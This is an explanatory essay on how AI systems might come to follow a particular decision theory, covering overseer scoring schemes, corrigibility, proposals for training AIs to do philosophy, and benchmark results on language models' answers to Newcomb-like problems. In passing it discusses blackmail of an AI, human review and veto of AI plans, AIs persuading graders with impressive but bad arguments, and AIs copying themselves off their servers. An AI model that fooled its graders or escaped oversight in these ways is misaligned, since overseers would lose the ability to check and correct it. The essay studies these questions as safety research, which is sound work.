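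Christiano accepts that a poor decision theory would do some harm in the short term, but considers other problems much more pressing. His examples are how to search for good solutions and learn from limited data without producing a system that works against its users. He thinks these problems are more likely to kill people by default, that both MIRI's approaches and his own require solutions to them, and that researchers can make progress on them now. He doesn't think progress in decision theory would make them much easier. He also sees a reasonable chance that a better understanding of AIs that people direct one action at a time will make the decision theory problem obsolete. Before doing more work on that problem, he wanted its advocates to explain what a simple AI of this kind would get wrong if it used causal decision theory.

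Retro Blackmail is one possible answer if the AI really decides by CDT. An AI that is trying to do what people would approve of might still accept the patch, since it would consider whether they would want it patched. Much then depends on whether the AI's final decision is based on CDT or on human approval.

### Avoiding contested theories

In the replies to Tyre, the participant who compared decision theories with values also suggested making AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible". A *corrigible* AI lets people correct it. Christiano uses the word very broadly in *Corrigibility*, for an AI that helps people find and fix mistakes in its design, stay informed, clarify their preferences and remain in control. An AI corrigible about decision theory would try to avoid actions that rely on a theory people might reject on reflection, and would help them work out which theory they accept. The participant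 had no view on whether this was more or less promising for decision theories than for values.

Such an AI could do ordinary work freely, since the theories lead to the same choices there. It could also put off many contested acts, such as rewriting its decision procedure, simulating a rival at length or bargaining with distant civilizations. It would lose little by waiting if the opportunity were still there after people had made up their minds.

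The rule is harder to apply when the AI can't wait. In Newcomb's problem, it could avoid taking sides between CDT and LDT by taking neither box, but both theories rank that last. Once the blackmailer has released the computer virus, the AI has a day to pay or refuse. Either choice relies on a contested theory, and doing nothing amounts to refusing.

The AI could ask people what to do, but then the blackmailer only has to predict their answer. If they would tell it to pay, the blackmailer releases the virus. An AI that defers to people is therefore about as easy to blackmail as they are, unless its builders give it a policy of refusing in advance.

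Bostrom discusses a more formal review, in which people see an AI's plans before it carries them out. An *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, could forecast what would happen if people switched on a more powerful system. Bostrom would give the reviewer a simple veto that works only a few times, to discourage attempts to adjust every detail of the future. One reader of his book doubted that people could keep supervising trillions of AIs that were each smarter and faster than a human. Changes of decision theory may be easier to supervise, since an AI might need only one or two, but the reviewers would have to understand the changes they approved.

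### How an overseer's scores shape the agent

Arthur estimates what Hugh would say, whereas an AI in reinforcement learning receives actual scores, and how those scores are calculated can determine which decision theory it follows. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analysed agents that choose the act with the highest expected score. The overseer scores each act by its expected utility. The agent and the overseer can each calculate expectations as either EDT or CDT does.

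In Oesterheld's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. The result depends on whether the overseer sees how much money the agent gets before giving the score:

| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice and scores by EDT | Overseer sees only the choice and scores by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | both boxes | one box | both boxes |
| EDT agent | one box | one box | both boxes |

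An overseer who sees the money scores the agent by the amount. The overseer's own decision theory makes no difference, because the overseer learns nothing more about the payoff from the agent's choice. The agent is in effect playing for the money itself, and it follows its own theory.

Now suppose the winnings go into a hidden investment, so the overseer sees only the choice. An overseer who uses EDT gives one-boxing 900,000 points (0.9 × 1,000,000) and two-boxing 101,000 points (0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000). Even a CDT agent takes one box, because its choice causes the score. An overseer who uses CDT gives two-boxing 1,000 points more than one-boxing, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes. The score R depends on the act a and on nothing else linked to a, so E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a] and both kinds of agent make the same choice.

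If the agent has taken one box, an overseer who accepts CDT agrees that it probably got the million, so 900,000 is the accurate score. But accurate scores will teach the agent to take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. To teach it to take both, the overseer has to give scores that inaccurately estimate what the agent earned.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer should have the overseer score each act before learning anything new about its results. The scores will be less accurate, so the agent may learn more slowly. Scoring this way could change the outcome for the value-based learners that ended up taking both boxes because their rewards were the actual payoffs. If they received 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, whatever their policy, they would learn to take one. If the overseer considers both the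 act and its results, designers need to ensure that the agent and the overseer use the same theory.

The analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and knows how the overseer calculates scores. It leaves out non-causal links between copies of a program, though Oesterheld expects the results to extend to them. It also doesn't establish which decision theory current training methods produce.

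### What to ask people, and how long they should think

Deferring to human judgement may be easier than it seems, because people who will never agree about which act is rational might still agree about what kind of AI to build. *Christiano decision theory excerpt* transcribes an interview with Robert Wiblin in which Christiano says that even causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI that uses CDT, because building one has bad consequences. He thinks much of their disagreement with supporters of updateless theories is about how to use the word "right".

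But this would help only if people were asked the right question, and U′(a) may be the wrong one. A causal decision theorist who rates single acts will rate two-boxing higher, and so produce the AI that he or she would not have recommended. The same person would prefer one-boxing if asked, before the predictor had acted, to rate whole policies. But if people remained convinced of CDT after reflecting, the AI would still follow CDT in disregarding earlier predictions.

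How long the person reflects also matters. Christiano warns that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide they were living in a simulation. He is more comfortable asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, because Hugh's values and beliefs would probably not change much in that time. But a few hours is very little time for a question that philosophers have disagreed about since 1969.

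Christiano's solution is to improve the overseer gradually. Arthur can advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, or act as the overseer for a more powerful successor, and Hugh can approve changes to the way Arthur makes decisions. No step requires anyone to imagine centuries of thought. Christiano expects this process to work as long as the early overseers approve of handing over to more capable ones and can recognize an improvement. In decision theory, people have found improvements hard to recognize. Hugh could easily spot a new overseer's arithmetic mistake, but if it told him to take both boxes, he might not know whether it had become wiser or gone wrong.

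## Whether an AI can do the philosophy

If Hugh can't tell whether his new overseer has become wiser or gone wrong, he needs someone who is good at arguing about decision theory, and that could be the AI itself. Like a philosopher, an AI could try each theory on hard cases, look for the principles behind the verdicts, and weigh the objections, instead of asking which successor has the highest expected utility by its present theory. A CDT agent might reach LDT by argument, though it never will by applying CDT.

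### Wei Dai's case for working on method

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thinks that builders are more likely to succeed by giving an AI good philosophical method than a finished decision theory. Nobody has formally defined what counts as a flaw in a decision theory, and a proposed definition might itself be flawed. Researchers can only search for cases where a theory goes wrong, and they can't rule out cases that nobody has thought of.

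The same worry seems to apply to philosophical method. In response, Dai guesses that correct philosophical method has a larger *basin of attraction* than correct decision theory. The basin of a fixed point is the set of starting points from which a process leads to it. For example, repeatedly pressing a calculator's square-root key takes any positive number towards 1, so every positive number is in the basin of 1. If Dai is right, builders could get the method somewhat wrong and the AI would still correct it, whereas an AI that started with a flawed decision theory might end up with something like Son-of-CDT.

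*Metaphilosophy* is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it reliable. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai describes three ways for builders to deal with unsolved philosophical problems:

- They could solve all the problems first and program in the answers. They would then have to foresee every philosophical problem that the AI will ever meet.
- They could have the AI consult the minds of human philosophers, real or modelled, without understanding how philosophers reach their conclusions. Dai calls this *black-box* metaphilosophical AI, and puts Christiano's indirect approach in this group.
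- They could understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm, which Dai calls the *white-box* approach.

Dai objects to the black box because people can't easily test or debug something they don't understand. The AI might also need superhuman abilities before it could work out what the philosophers would conclude, in which case no one could safely test it beforehand. One commenter suggested putting detailed computer emulations of real people in the box. Engineers could test the emulations separately, and the AI would only have to care about what the emulations concluded. Dai replied that such emulations would probably arrive too late, because people would first build cruder AI inspired by the brain.

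Dai considers the white-box approach perhaps the most promising of the three but isn't optimistic about it. Few people have tried to work out what philosophy is, so there is no strong evidence that the task is too hard for humans, but no visible progress either.

### Testing the evidence for a large basin

Dai draws his evidence from people. It seems clear to him that the decision theory they already use, if they use one at all, would not lead them to the correct one, but he finds it plausible that their way of doing philosophy would lead them to correct philosophical method.

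The first half of this claim is hard to check. People change their minds about Newcomb's problem through philosophical argument, so nobody has seen what would happen if human decision-making had to improve itself without philosophy. The analysis of Son-of-CDT is better evidence that the basin around a correct decision theory is small.

For the second half, there are some examples of philosophers using their methods to correct those same methods. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by logic or open to empirical test. The rule itself seemed to meet neither condition, and most philosophers gave it up. Dai has pointed to the idea of the naturalistic fallacy (roughly, the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural), which helped discredit a lot of bad moral philosophy.

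These examples show philosophers catching errors, but not that they will all eventually agree. Half a century of argument about Newcomb's problem has produced better statements of each position but no agreement. In response to a critic who pointed out that intellectuals were often the most committed believers in ideologies that turned out badly, Dai also concedes that people who have learned some philosophical reasoning may do worse than people who have learned none, until they learn more. An AI at that stage could do great damage before its reasoning improved.

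Human philosophers also catch each other's mistakes. When one misses an objection, usually a rival sees it or a student notices it 30 years later, whereas a million copies of one AI may all miss it. Dai's guess could still be right as a comparison, since a method that sometimes corrects itself is better than a decision theory that never does. But the human record gives little idea of how large the basin is, or whether an AI trained on human writing would start inside it.

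### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky explained in 2012 why he was sceptical of plans to have an AI answer philosophical questions that its builders can't answer. In his view, these questions are hard because nobody knows which procedure gives the right answer, not because the calculation is too long for a human mind. Anyone who did know the procedure could probably find the answer with fairly little computing power. He compared such plans to a program that needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will. He didn't think it impossible to know that a computation will correctly answer a question one has no idea how to solve, but he thought claims to know this were very unreliable.

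Dai has compared philosophy with factoring a large number, where looking for a good algorithm is much easier than looking for the factors by hand. The comparison leaves out an important difference in how answers can be checked. If an algorithm outputs 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can check this by multiplying them, but nobody has a similar check for the claim that LDT is the correct decision theory.

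The most important part of Yudkowsky's objection, as AI's success in mathematics shows, is that builders often can't tell a good answer in decision theory from a bad one. Mathematicians often don't know any procedure that will find a proof of an open conjecture, but AI systems have found such proofs anyway, because people and computers can recognize a correct proof. So builders can use an AI to answer questions they don't know how to answer, provided they can recognize a good answer.

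Another reply is that people do philosophy without being able to say how. A language model learned grammar from examples that no linguist had fully explained, and it might learn philosophical reasoning the same way. Dai regards teaching by example as a long shot and a fallback for builders who run out of time. Yudkowsky's objection still partly applies, because the builders would not know whether the AI had learned the method or only how philosophers write.

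### Doing philosophy as people would endorse

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), is less demanding than either of them. He sees philosophy largely as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People know roughly what counts as manipulation between two adults, but they have no settled view on an AI that can predict how a person will react to every possible phrasing of a question. The AI can't settle this by asking them, because its choice of wording would decide the answer. It will have to extend the concept itself, and Carlsmith wants it to do so in a way that people would endorse if they thought about it.

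Carlsmith calls this *human-like* philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, especially in ethics. An AI must be both able and disposed to reason this way. He worries more about the disposition, because a superintelligent system would understand human philosophy better than humans do but might use some other method in its own decisions. He adds that ability could still matter early on, if people need help from AIs that are not yet superintelligent.

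Carlsmith doesn't think people have to solve decision theory now, or even settle how they eventually will. He writes that "we need to take the next few steps well". His first step is to build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue. This takes little philosophical subtlety, since everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't kill people or copy itself off its servers. Those AIs could then help with the harder questions. Many philosophical mistakes are also survivable, and people make them all the time.

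But he lists decision theory among the subjects where a wrong approach could be catastrophic, because of its role in conflicts and negotiations. This limits how long anyone can postpone it. An AI loses little by leaving the ethics of space settlement for later, but it may have to answer a blackmailer now. "Human-like" is also a less useful standard here than in ethics. If people care about a particular notion of honesty, that may be enough reason for an AI to adopt it, but a blackmailer who has correctly predicted that the AI will pay will take the money whether or not its reasoning was human-like.

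In the comments on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai replied that the essay makes the task look too easy. Carlsmith proposes collecting good examples of philosophical reasoning and having skilled people grade what AIs produce, with AI help. Dai doubts that this can work with known techniques. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and no experiment shows who was right. A system far more capable than its graders might find arguments that impress them without being good, and might seem competent at philosophy while lacking an important part of the skill.

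Dai also asks whose philosophy the AI should learn. Philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, including about method. Builders could impose their own tradition on everyone else or have AIs reproduce the whole range of traditions, mistakes included, and Dai finds neither acceptable. (Carlsmith treats this as another version of the question of whose values an AI should have, and leaves it open.)

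Dai worries about an AI that surpasses people at most things but lags behind in philosophy. By the time one exists, it might be too late to stop. He later noticed that this could be avoided if the AIs themselves realized that they are bad at philosophy and understood why that is a reason to pause. He expects them to lack this judgement by default too, though it may be easier to teach than philosophy.

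### Training by grading the next generation

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that the world could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for hope is that studying Newcomb's problem doesn't require a laboratory, so progress could be fast. Another is that people gained their philosophical ability as a by-product of general intelligence, without evolution rewarding them for solving such problems, and AIs might gain it the same way.

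The post describes two training schemes. In the first, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to train a better AI. That AI grades the next generation, and so on. Graders are supposed to ignore whether they agree with the conclusions, unless one is so absurd that the reasoning behind it must be flawed. The scheme relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write.

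How well this works depends on how often the graders are right. Suppose in each generation they choose between two candidates, one a step better than they are and one a step worse. If they pick the better one 70 per cent of the time, each generation gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 steps on average, so ten generations gain four. If they pick it half the time, the average gain is zero. If a shared mistake lowers this to 45 per cent, they lose an average of one step every ten generations, even though each generation may still approve of the next.

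In the discussion of the post on Forethought's site, one reader saw no reason to believe that recognizing good philosophy is easier than doing it. It probably is easier for some tasks, since someone can notice that an argument is invalid without being able to invent a better one. But the dispute about CDT isn't mainly about invalid arguments. Skilled defenders of CDT and LDT can both reason carefully from their own starting points, and a grader who ignores conclusions would have to give both high marks. Bentham's Bulldog raises this possibility for ethics, where the ideal Kantian may be no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. The ladder might then produce better and better defenders of whichever theory the first AI happened to hold.

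The suggested safeguard is to run several self-improving AIs and trust the answers on which they agree. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had learned from different sources, but today's models have mostly learned from similar ones.

### Choosing methods by their success elsewhere

In the second scheme, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent AIs that follow different rules of reasoning. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another on simple general principles. Developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the best performer about philosophy.

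An AI with bad habits of reasoning, such as ignoring evidence against its own view, would probably lose such a contest. It is less clear that the contest would help decide between CDT and LDT, since AIs that favour either theory can make all the same predictions. The winner's opinion of Newcomb's problem might therefore have nothing to do with why it won.

Developers could add games against predictors or copies and count the winnings. But they would have to decide whose winnings to count and what to compare them with, and a supporter of CDT could reject the result for the same reasons as before.

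Bentham's Bulldog admits that the reasoning that works best in fields where answers can be checked may not work best elsewhere, but thinks no other plan comes closer to assurance. A reader replied that people could adjust for the differences between fields, and suggested asking whether an AI's philosophical principles seem plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog would add test questions from philosophy where people are confident of the answer. These changes would probably help, but they would make the scheme rely more on human philosophical judgement, and it was attractive because it seemed to need so little.

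### What language models make of Newcomblike problems

Language models already know a great deal about decision theory. *DTBench*, a test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has 407 questions with definite answers about situations that involve predictors and copies, and another 130 about the model's own attitude. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions by hand, and random guessing scores 40 per cent on those with definite answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of these right.

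A score like this shows that a model can work out what each theory recommends, but not that it can tell which theory to follow. The attitude questions are more relevant to that. Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that more capable models were more likely to take one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested the models of early 2026 and found that they all did. "Smoking" refers to a problem, much like Newcomb's problem with a gene, in which the same gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer. Smoking doesn't affect whether one has the gene, so CDT and LDT both recommend it to someone who enjoys it. Models that take one box and also smoke are giving the answers LDT recommends.

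A follow-up to DTBench compared each model's score on the factual questions with how often it rejected CDT on the attitude questions. The correlation was 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

Models that understand decision theory better tend to favor CDT less, which could be good news for delegation, but their better understanding may not be the cause. Among Anthropic's leading models, the preference against CDT correlates just as strongly with release date, so anything that changed steadily from one model to the next could explain it. The training text is one candidate. A reader of *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, a June 2025 post, noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega" and framed the problem as CDT versus EDT. People on LessWrong write about it that way, and most of them take one box. If the models learned the answer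 there, they are doing little more than repeating the forum's majority view.

The answers also depend on the wording. Someone who ran a separate set of philosophy questions found that Fable took both boxes by default, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Emery Cooper found a DTBench question with the same structure as a version of the smoking problem but a different story, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the answer that corresponds to not smoking. Cooper also warns that some attitude questions measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will learn to behave as CDT recommends. Opus said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of LDT might also say no.

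Training can change these attitudes without giving the model any new argument. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the open model Kimi K2.6 played the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other lost 1. The experimenters took 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

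Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate. The scores are:

- for each cooperator: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47
- for each defector: (12 × 2) / 15 = 1.6
- for the whole group, on average: 0.75

Training therefore strengthens defection and weakens cooperation, even though each attempt would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected. Simple reinforcement learners drifted towards two-boxing in much the same way. Kimi's stated opinions also changed, which is a new result. After 70 steps of training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked directly. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and two moved the other way.

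The experimenters designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, and they don't know how large it would be in a commercial model. But the effect is a serious problem for both schemes that *Can AI do philosophy?* describes. If the first AI in the ladder had learned CDT this way, the ladder would have a grader with a bias that no philosopher had argued for. In Shulman's contest, the developers might create the bias themselves by training the contestants on games scored one player at a time.

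### Judging what nobody can check

To improve its decision theory by argument, an AI would need to tell good arguments from bad ones when the conclusion is disputed. Cooper and colleagues test this ability with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. Experts rated each argument, and the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and theirs, multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, the test's makers put the highest achievable score at about 85, because the experts don't fully agree.

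This test makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. DTBench makes up another 20 per cent, and the rest comes from a test of whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, where the ceiling is about 91. The leading models' scores have risen steadily since late 2024. However, one researcher, Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. A high score therefore means a model judges arguments much as Cooper and a few colleagues do, and such a model would share any blind spots they have.

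Models have done much worse at judging research plans. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 out of five. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher felt confident about and scored at least two points apart. The best model, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77 per cent.

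With only 92 pairs, the model's score could easily be off by ten points. Random guessing would match the researchers' choices in 55 or more pairs about 4 per cent of the time, and almost all the other models scored even closer to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. They may have been unlucky, but their scores give no sign that this kind of judgement improves as models become more generally capable. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

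The human researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussing their verdicts. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77 per cent by having them talk and then keeping only the confident verdicts. Anyone who did the same for decision theory would probably have to drop Newcomb's problem.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models chose similar topics and general methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach. In a blinded review, experts rated the models' more unusual ideas lowest of all, which suggests that these were not good ideas people had overlooked.

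Results are very different where a computer can score the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers. Some alignment research can be scored too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using feedback from a weaker one. Each rung of the escalating ladder has to do the same, but without a measurable result to aim at.

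An AI with this mixture of abilities could be very good at proving what follows from a decision theory and still be a poor judge of whether to adopt it. The gap may close. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on their test of arguments around August 2027. At that ceiling, models would agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. That level of agreement among experts has not been enough to settle Newcomb's problem.
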